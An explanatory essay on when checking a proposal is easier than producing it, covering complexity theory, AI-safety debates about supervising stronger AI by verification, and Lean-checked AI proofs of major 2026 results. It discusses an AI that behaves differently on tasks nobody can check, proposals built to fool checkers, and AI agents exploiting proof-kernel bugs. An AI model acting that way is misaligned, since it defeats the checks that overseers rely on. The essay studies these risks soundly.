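# When verifying a proposal is easier than generating it: what a weaker veto holder can and cannot judge

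## Why checking can be easier than producing

A veto holder is a person or body that can approve or refuse a proposal but does not write it. Examples are a president deciding whether to sign a bill, a regulator reviewing a drug company's application, and an editor deciding whether a journal will print a paper. The proposer produces the plan, proof, program or forecast, and may be much more capable than the veto holder. It may have more staff or a ten-year head start on the problem, or it may be a computer system that works faster than any person. Finding a good answer often takes far more work than recognising one. Where it does, a weaker veto holder can keep some control over a stronger proposer just by checking its proposals, even if it could not have written them.

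Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes more work than checking a proposed pair. Someone using trial division tests the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and 22 of them leave a remainder before 83 divides the number exactly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. Trial division on a 100-digit number can require testing something like 10^50 candidate divisors, while multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes about 2,500 single-digit multiplications.

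A proposer who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) much faster than by trial division. So "hard to produce" only means hard using the methods people have found so far.

Generation is producing a proposal that meets a goal, and verification is finding out whether a given proposal meets it. Verification needs a specification, an exact statement of what the proposal must achieve. Here, the proposal must be two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. A check can accept a bad proposal (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false rejection). Multiplying the two numbers avoids both errors if the veto holder does the arithmetic correctly.

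### Problems with quick checks

Computer scientists have a precise version of this asymmetry. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It defines NP as the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and no certificate can make a false "yes" pass. Factoring can be posed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether 8,051 has a divisor between 2 and 89, for which the certificate is 83.

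The standard example is 3-SAT, whose input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies the whole list. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. Finding one by the obvious method can mean trying all 2^n settings of n variables, which is about 10^15 for 50 variables. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

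Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists as unsolved. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Their evidence is largely that people have searched for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems in scheduling, routing, logic and biology for half a century without finding one, even though a fast algorithm for any of these problems would have led to fast algorithms for all the others.

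A proof that P ≠ NP, however, has to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) criticized an article in the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. They wrote that the argument "falls far short of a proof" because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem. If they are right, the journal's review produced a false pass, even though the reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute certain polynomials. Even if correct, these would leave P versus NP open. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP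 might not be far away, according to a Czech news report, Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Problems in NP are guaranteed a quick check only for "yes" answers. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length by adding up the legs, but ruling out a shorter trip was much harder. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, 69 fewer than Helsgaun's, and on 20 May 2004 they proved that his was the shortest. Eurasia Review puts the whole computation at about 85 years of work for a single reference computer. Similarly, a veto holder can easily check whether a plan comes in under budget, but judging whether it is the best plan available requires knowing something about every plan the proposer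 left out.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 3-SAT, P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so slower algorithms that are still vastly faster than trying every setting of the variables could still exist. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger statement, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that there is some constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time O(2^(εn)). Roughly, if the hypothesis holds, the work doubles each time some fixed number of variables is added, even with the best possible algorithm.

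In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(εn) for any ε > 0. The factor shrinks slowly, though. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, it is about 0.97 at a million variables, 0.66 at 2^100 variables and 0.16 at 2^6000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, using a simplified model, that no algorithm in the family it studies gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, a number with some 1,800 digits.

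Theorists have more to revise than practitioners do. Hundreds of papers prove that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, some problem takes at least a certain amount of time to solve. The computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov estimated that around 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's account of a *WIRED* report. But Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results survive, slightly weakened, under a more cautious assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990 and that the new algorithms do not contradict. For 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis excluded every running time of the form 2^(o(n)), while the 1990 assumption excludes only 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) for every constant ε > 0.

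Some problems would get faster algorithms, at least in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names vertex cover (choosing a small set of points in a network so that every link touches one of them) and independent set (choosing many points with no links between them). Problems whose solution must form one connected piece apparently do not benefit, because a natural translation of connectedness into 3-SAT uses on the order of n log n variables, which is enough to cancel the gain.

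None of this would settle P versus NP, since the new running time is nowhere near polynomial. A veto holder can still rely on checking being easier than finding, because checking a proposed setting takes one pass down the list and finding one is no easier in practice than it was in September. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result poses no security threat at present, though future extensions might call for stronger encryption (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

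OpenAI said it had verified its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a proof, The Tribune reported on 27 October. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but that bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. "A company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment," Paturi told AFP. In November the review was still under way, and a notice on its public forum warned readers not to mistake participation for certification. On 25 November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released a preprint with another argument against the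 hypothesis.

The hypothesis is very probably false, and specialists have mostly stopped waiting for formal confirmation. Brunner and colleagues treat it as false, as does *Lowered crossover points*, while *Monotone Local Search* keeps to the wording "claim to refute". In early December, Eurasia Review was still describing the two results as claims, and nobody had yet formally confirmed the refutation.

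Impagliazzo was gloomier about the division of labour. Researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He said AI now looks set to do most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain "until next year, when AI progresses further".

### The case for supervising AI by checking

Several AI safety researchers have built a strategy on the difference between checking and producing. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* starts from a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they rate highly. AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably judge stays the same, so at some point the ratings become much less meaningful. Leike's solution relies on what he calls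 a really general principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. He cites NP and P, as well as two everyday examples. Sports spectators can see who is winning even if they could never play at that level, and smartphone buyers can tell which phone they prefer without being able to build one.

Leike's main example is software. A person who reads a large program will miss bugs, but if an AI assistant points to a line and names an input on which it misbehaves, the person can confirm the bug with far less effort than finding it would have taken. Leike and his colleagues tried something similar with summaries. People looked for flaws in summaries by an AI, summaries by humans, and human summaries with a flaw planted on purpose. In every group, they found more flaws when they also had critiques written by a model. Leike described the effect as still rather subtle and conceded that the planted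 flaws may not have been hard ones.

Leike then applies the idea in steps. People train an assistant only on tasks they can judge unaided, use its help to judge somewhat harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. This requires trusting the assistant, which might learn to recognise the tasks on which nobody can check it and behave differently there. Leike said that he did not really know how to prevent that. He also allows exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than producing. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and scribbling a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine. (Someone in the audience pointed out that anyone can verify a digital signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make it.) He claims that the exceptions lie mostly outside the work people would want to give AI. He counts AI safety research as work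 that people can check, which is the most disputed part of his argument.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, has defended the same principle with more examples. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. In his own field, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Seeing that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena is easier than inventing the theory, and testing a graphics chip is easier than building it. He thinks the pattern extends to philosophy and futurism, but admits that other people's intuitions differ there and that he isn't sure how to argue the point with them.

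Many of these examples depend on conditions. Software is easier to judge if the checker can run it and has good tests and a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why. Judging a machine-learning paper may require replicating its results or looking at its code. In such cases the proposer supplies something beyond the proposal itself, which serves the same purpose as a certificate in NP.

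### Programs that halt, and piles of sand

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, thinks the appeal to NP proves very little. NP is the class of problems whose answers are quick to check, and the fact that some of them are hard to solve does not show whether the problems people care about belong to the class. His example of a case outside NP is computer programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops will do, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose some program H could always decide this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's output, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

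The number 8,051 is a small example of this. A proposer asked for a product of two primes can multiply 83 by 97 and hand over 8,051 in a moment. A checker who gets only the number has to look for its factors by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Christiano replies that a veto holder can reject unclear cases instead of classifying every one. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches. Deciding whether it qualifies would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the person can simply ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if a proposer submits a program that halts only if the axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, the veto holder can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Other participants in the exchange would also require the proposer to supply a proof with every program, and would refuse any proof that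 is too hard to follow. For 8,051, the proposer would have to supply the factors along with the number.

Rejecting every program that doesn't clearly halt works, but it also rejects some programs that do halt. These false rejections do little harm because programs that clearly halt are plentiful. Where good proposals are few and all of them are unclear, however, a veto holder who refuses everything unclear may approve nothing.

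Wentworth's reply concerns a different error, the false pass. Asking the proposer to try again helps when a proposal looks unclear, but not when it looks clear and is wrong. A proposer under pressure to get approval may search for proposals that fool both the test and the person who designed it. Wentworth adds that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check. He argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and suggests that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

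Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. Delegation needs a meaningful chance of catching fraud, and investigators have that. He accepted that showing an arbitrary piece of software to be secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and a defender has to search everywhere. But a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, if only by carrying out the attack, and AI systems can do the reporting. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people find really hard to confirm even after someone reports it. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so their absence from the record is weak evidence that they don't exist. Christiano suggested looking for milder cases, where confirming a flaw takes ten hours or a hundred, or a lot of expertise. He had looked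 at some results from a contest for C programs with deliberately hidden misbehaviour, and found that laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out.

Another participant pointed out that fixing each flaw an assistant reports does not show that none remain. One example is enough to show that a program fails on some input, but the claim that it never fails covers all inputs, like the claim that no shorter tour of Sweden exists. A veto holder usually wants this second kind of claim before saying yes. The reports are only as good as the assistant's skill at finding flaws and its willingness to report them. How much that matters depends on the stakes. A fair chance of detection may deter a human fraudster who has a career to lose, and an insurer can tolerate some fraud, but it gives little reassurance where a single false pass would be a disaster.

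Checking can fail even without an adversary. Wentworth gives the example of a chair. A buyer can sit on it in the shop and find it comfortable, then weeks later have a sore neck because the chair, desk and screen together hold the head at a bad angle. Even then, the cause isn't obvious. His critics replied that it is easy to check a chair's central property, that one can sit on it, and that easy checks on some properties are worth having. They are right, but sitting on the chair in the shop doesn't reveal the neck problem.

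### Five questions

How much a veto holder can rely on a check depends on the case, and mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the veto holder state what success is? For 8,051 the specification covers everything that anyone wants from the answer. "A comfortable chair" does not, and a proposal can meet an incomplete specification perfectly and still be a bad one.

2. Does the answer come before commitment? Commitment is the point after which a refusal no longer undoes the proposal. A buyer who can return the chair after three months can afford to find out late. With a chair that the shop won't take back, the same sore neck teaches a lesson only for next time.

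3. Does the check hold against a proposer trying to pass it? No amount of cunning makes 83 × 93 equal 8,051. A tired person reading ten thousand lines of code is a softer target, and a check that works well on honest mistakes may work badly on a proposer that has learned what the checker looks for.

4. Can the result be credited to the proposal? Often this takes a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the proposal, and nobody gets to observe that directly. The product of 83 and 97 is the same whatever else goes on in the world. An economy that recovers after a new policy might have recovered anyway. Leike, for all his confidence about checking in general, wondered aloud whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policy is good, and answered that he didn't know.

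5. Does checking cost much less than producing? If the veto holder has to redo the proposer's work to be sure of it, the veto holder needs the proposer's abilities, and the whole advantage of only having to say yes or no is gone. Refusals cost something too, since each "try again" uses up time during which nobody has the medicine, the program or the policy.

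## Computer-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis and two other results of 2026

Mathematicians have always checked proofs they could not have found themselves. Journals send proofs to referees, who look for errors and advise the editor whether to publish. This works only if the referees can follow the whole argument. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof relied partly on computer calculations far too long to redo by hand. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and ended up "99% sure" that it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

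Hales wanted to remove the referees' remaining 1% of doubt about his proof of the Kepler conjecture. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write the proof out in enough detail for a computer to check every step. It finished in August 2014, and most of those eleven years went into putting the proof in that form. A veto holder would like the proposer to do this work, but few proposers could spare the effort. By 2026 AI systems had greatly reduced it.

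### How Lean checks a proof

The best-known computer-checked proofs of 2026 use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. A Lean file contains statements and, separately, their proofs. The slides *Lean* give a small example, the statement that 3 is odd, where "n is odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. To prove it, the user supplies k = 1, and Lean confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If the user supplies k = 2, the result is 5 and Lean rejects the proof. The number k plays the same role as the factor 83 did for 8,051.

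The slides also prove that the square of every odd number is odd. The proof is a rule for turning one k into another. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so 2k² + 2k is the number that shows n² to be odd. This rule is a finite certificate for a claim about infinitely many numbers, which testing examples could never prove. A veto holder who wants to know that something never fails can get a definite answer if someone finds a proof, though the proof may be enormous.

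People and AI models write Lean proofs with many shortcuts. A large part of Lean translates these into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small component called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If the translation goes wrong, the kernel should reject the result. So the user has to trust the kernel, but not the translation or whoever wrote the proof. It doesn't matter if an AI model failed thousands of times before producing a proof that passed.

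The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the user meant to prove. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, which offers some protection. But if an error made a statement easier to prove than intended, the kernel would accept a valid proof of it, and the veto holder would see a pass even though the intended result had not been proved.

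Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and users can add new axioms. A reviewer therefore asks Lean to list the axioms the final theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal, the second is the axiom of choice, and the third governs how Lean merges objects that count as equivalent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

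Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula gives roughly how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error in that formula to the zeros of what is now called the zeta function, meaning the inputs at which it equals zero. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the others are complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. If so, the error in the formula is as small as it can possibly be. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer in 2021 that trillions of these other zeros have real part 1/2, but a single exception further out would make the hypothesis false.

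On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, even without trying to understand it. On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They organised their reasons around four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

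The first was whether the Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement in Mathlib well over a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. It says that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The n + 1 is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to return something for every input, so the statement excludes 1. A number theorist can check all this in a few minutes.

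The statements of other theorems are much harder to check. Another AI company, Axiom, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, the definitions needed to state the theorem run to about 5,600 lines, most of them outside Mathlib, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considered the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right, so the veto holder has to rely on the proposer's work to interpret the specification.

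The second question was whether the code compiles, that is, whether Lean can process all of it without errors. This can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since a program written by an AI could in principle delete his files. Within a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled his code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof.

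The third was whether the code proves that statement or something else with a similar name. Buzzard pointed to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, in which 290 theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem and confirmed that the statements matched.

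The last question was whether the proof is valid or the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. In August 2026 de Moura published two accounts of bugs that could have let the kernel accept a false proof. He wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such weaknesses and might also exploit them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers still took the possibility seriously enough to want several checkers written by different programmers, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

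Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran several of these on Alpöge's proof and posted the results the same evening. The table shows the results in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November. A module is one file of the library, and the export is the whole proof as a single list of elementary steps.

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
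|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 175,187 modules, one by one | all accepted | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, in the language Rust | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, in Lean | full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, in Lean | 175,187 modules, one by one | all accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps | finished about 21:55 UTC |
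| Lean's official kernel | full export | no verdict yet | still running |

The official kernel uses a single thread, so it takes a long time to check the export. The Lean and Mathlib communities counted the kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export by 21 November, but Sutherland's own run was still going on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). This matters little because the kernel had already accepted every module separately. Older versions of con-leche and a sister program, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they could not handle one kind of definition in it, but a newer build of con-leche could.

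Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Claude wrote both the program and that proof, under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. So the AI model that helped produce the Riemann proof also helped check it, which a suspicious veto holder might reasonably dislike. But the case doesn't depend on Claude, because Lean's official kernel checks con-leche's proof, and nanoda is an independent program that Lean users relied on before AI models became good at finding kernel bugs. Sutherland also published the export and the commands for checking it, so a sceptic whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the work without using an AI.

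James Maynard of Oxford told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof, Hindustan Times reported, while Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being wrong was approximately zero. The Kepler referees were about as certain as Maynard, but they had no practical way to reduce their remaining doubt. With Alpöge's proof, anyone with a large enough computer can do so by running another checker, which takes half an hour.

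The certificate covers exactly the claims stated in Lean. Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. That proof settles many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the generalised version. It does not cover the broader classes of functions for which they expect the same pattern, and Alpöge wrote that he expects to need more time for the next extension.

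### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that blow-up can happen. It published a 166-page written proof and a Lean version. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reported that the system found the proof in about 88 hours and that turning it into Lean took another 17 hours; the Flyspeck formalization took more than eleven years.

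In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it. The official problem allows such a force, but many mathematicians care more about a fluid with no force acting on it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the allowance a controversial loophole. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. On 11 September the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be deliberately unhurried. Lean could not have helped with this disagreement, because the statement OpenAI proved matches the official wording, which was looser than the question people wanted answered.

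Four weeks later, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reported a second difficulty, that the written proof and the Lean code diverge. The paper starts with an example that needs only school algebra, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, this argument for the claim: p(x) factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so p(x) ≥ 0.

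The argument has two errors. The factorisation is wrong, because (x − 1)(x + 1)² expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. At x = 0, the supposed factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². For x ≥ −1 the first factor is nonnegative and the second is a square, so the claim is true. When asked to turn the user's argument into Lean, the model worked out the right factorisation and returned a correct proof, which compiled. Anyone who took the successful compilation as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted an invalid proof.

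In OpenAI's paper the divergence is subtler. One of its lemmas concerns functions on a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that a point leaving on the right comes back on the left. Let F be a smooth function on this square with average zero, and let N be differentiation in the direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). Undoing N means finding the function φ with average zero for which Nφ = F. The lemma bounds all derivatives of φ up to order m in terms of derivatives of F. The question is how many derivatives of F the bound needs.

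F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), with larger k for finer ripples. Applying N multiplies each wave by a constant times v·k = (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so undoing N means dividing by the same number. Because √2 is irrational, v·k is zero only when k = (0, 0), but it can be very small. OpenAI's paper uses the bound 1/|v·k| ≤ C(1 + |k|) for nonzero k, where C is a constant. Undoing N can therefore increase a wave's coefficient by up to one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result can add m more.

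Suppose that the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded. The size of wave k in F is then at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). After the loss of m + 1 powers, wave k contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the whole sum is at most a constant times the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻² over r = 1, 2, 3, ..., which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the same estimate would give the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The written paper therefore assumes four more derivatives than it proves.

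The Lean code requires five. Its bound comes from a general-purpose lemma that uses four derivatives on top of the m + 1 already used, so the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴ when 1/|k|³ would be enough. Because the Lean theorem assumes more to reach the same conclusion, it is weaker than the paper's theorem and does not certify the paper's bound. Bastounis and colleagues found the same mismatch in several other places. They also found that, for a pressure estimate later in the paper, the Lean version proves a different bound, which depends on an extra quantity, by a substantially different argument.

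None of this undermines the final theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own five-derivative bounds throughout and still reaches the conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the researchers had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. A veto holder can rely on the Lean check when deciding whether to accept the theorem, but an editor deciding whether to print the 166 pages still needs referees.

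Bastounis and colleagues go further, arguing that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their result concerns arbitrary text with all its possible ambiguities. A veto holder can send an ambiguous proof back and ask for a clearer one, as Christiano did with programs that may or may not halt. But someone has to notice the ambiguity first, and the four-against-five mismatch was easy to miss.

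On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate 79-page paper arguing that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data, which they did not release with the paper but said would follow. In late November the file was still missing. The paper may well be right, and it is far shorter than the Riemann code, but nobody outside the team can fully check the result until the file is released, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explained.

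### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills problem

Physicists successfully use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians have never shown that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. Another of the Millennium problems is to prove this and also the "mass gap", the claim that the theory predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part. It did not publish the 1,147-page written proof, which a committee of five outside physicists would examine first.

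The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint reported that the physicists had first checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but withheld the written proof, saying they "do not claim to fully understand" it. This division of labour follows the argument from easy checking. Physicists who could not have produced the proof, and cannot follow it, judged whether the statement is the right one, the one thing software cannot judge, and left the reasoning to the kernel.

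The one thing they judged is what critics dispute. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, under which "weak-existence (compactness)" does not count as a solution unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. A compactness argument builds a sequence of approximations to the theory and shows that some of them must converge to a limit. This proves that a limit exists but establishes little about its properties. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only this weak kind of existence, and that calling it part of the Millennium problem was extremely misleading.

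The dispute is over whether the properties that OpenAI did prove are enough to meet the exception, and Lean has no bearing on that. Witten, who helped write the official description, called the result a "very important milestone", which suggests that he doesn't consider it empty, but not necessarily that he considers it a solution. On the wording, Woit's argument seems stronger unless someone shows that the proof establishes more about the limit than he says. The proof doesn't address the mass gap, and Witten guesses that a proof of that is "pretty far off".

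The Riemann hypothesis was specified in one line of Mathlib that specialists had vetted long before. For Yang–Mills, the committee had to decide whether a new formal statement captured a problem officially described in several pages of prose. The same software checked both proofs, but the Yang–Mills check deserves less confidence for this reason. It would deserve more if OpenAI released the written proof, since outsiders could then see what that proof was meant to establish. Woit notes that other groups began using AI agents to reconstruct an explanation from the Lean code within hours of its release, which makes the secrecy somewhat pointless.

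### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following it, so they usually learned something about why the theorem was true. Lean lets people check a proof without fully understanding it, as its users had noticed before AI systems wrote many proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, challenged them to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, about which he still had "small lingering doubts". According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it.

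Scholze at least understood the argument he had written, which is more than Alpöge claims. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a statement like the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that vanish to a high order at many points, and the natural way to build them is with derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so Alpöge's idea was to use a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the length is √X, he wrote in the note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

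Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Newspapers reported that a full written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that he also admitted the Lean code was "full of garbage" and expected much of it to prove unnecessary. An author who said this about a conventional paper would have trouble getting it refereed, but here it has no effect on whether the theorem is true.

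Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford told *The New York Times* that publishing a proof one doesn't fully understand was "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari compared him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual way.

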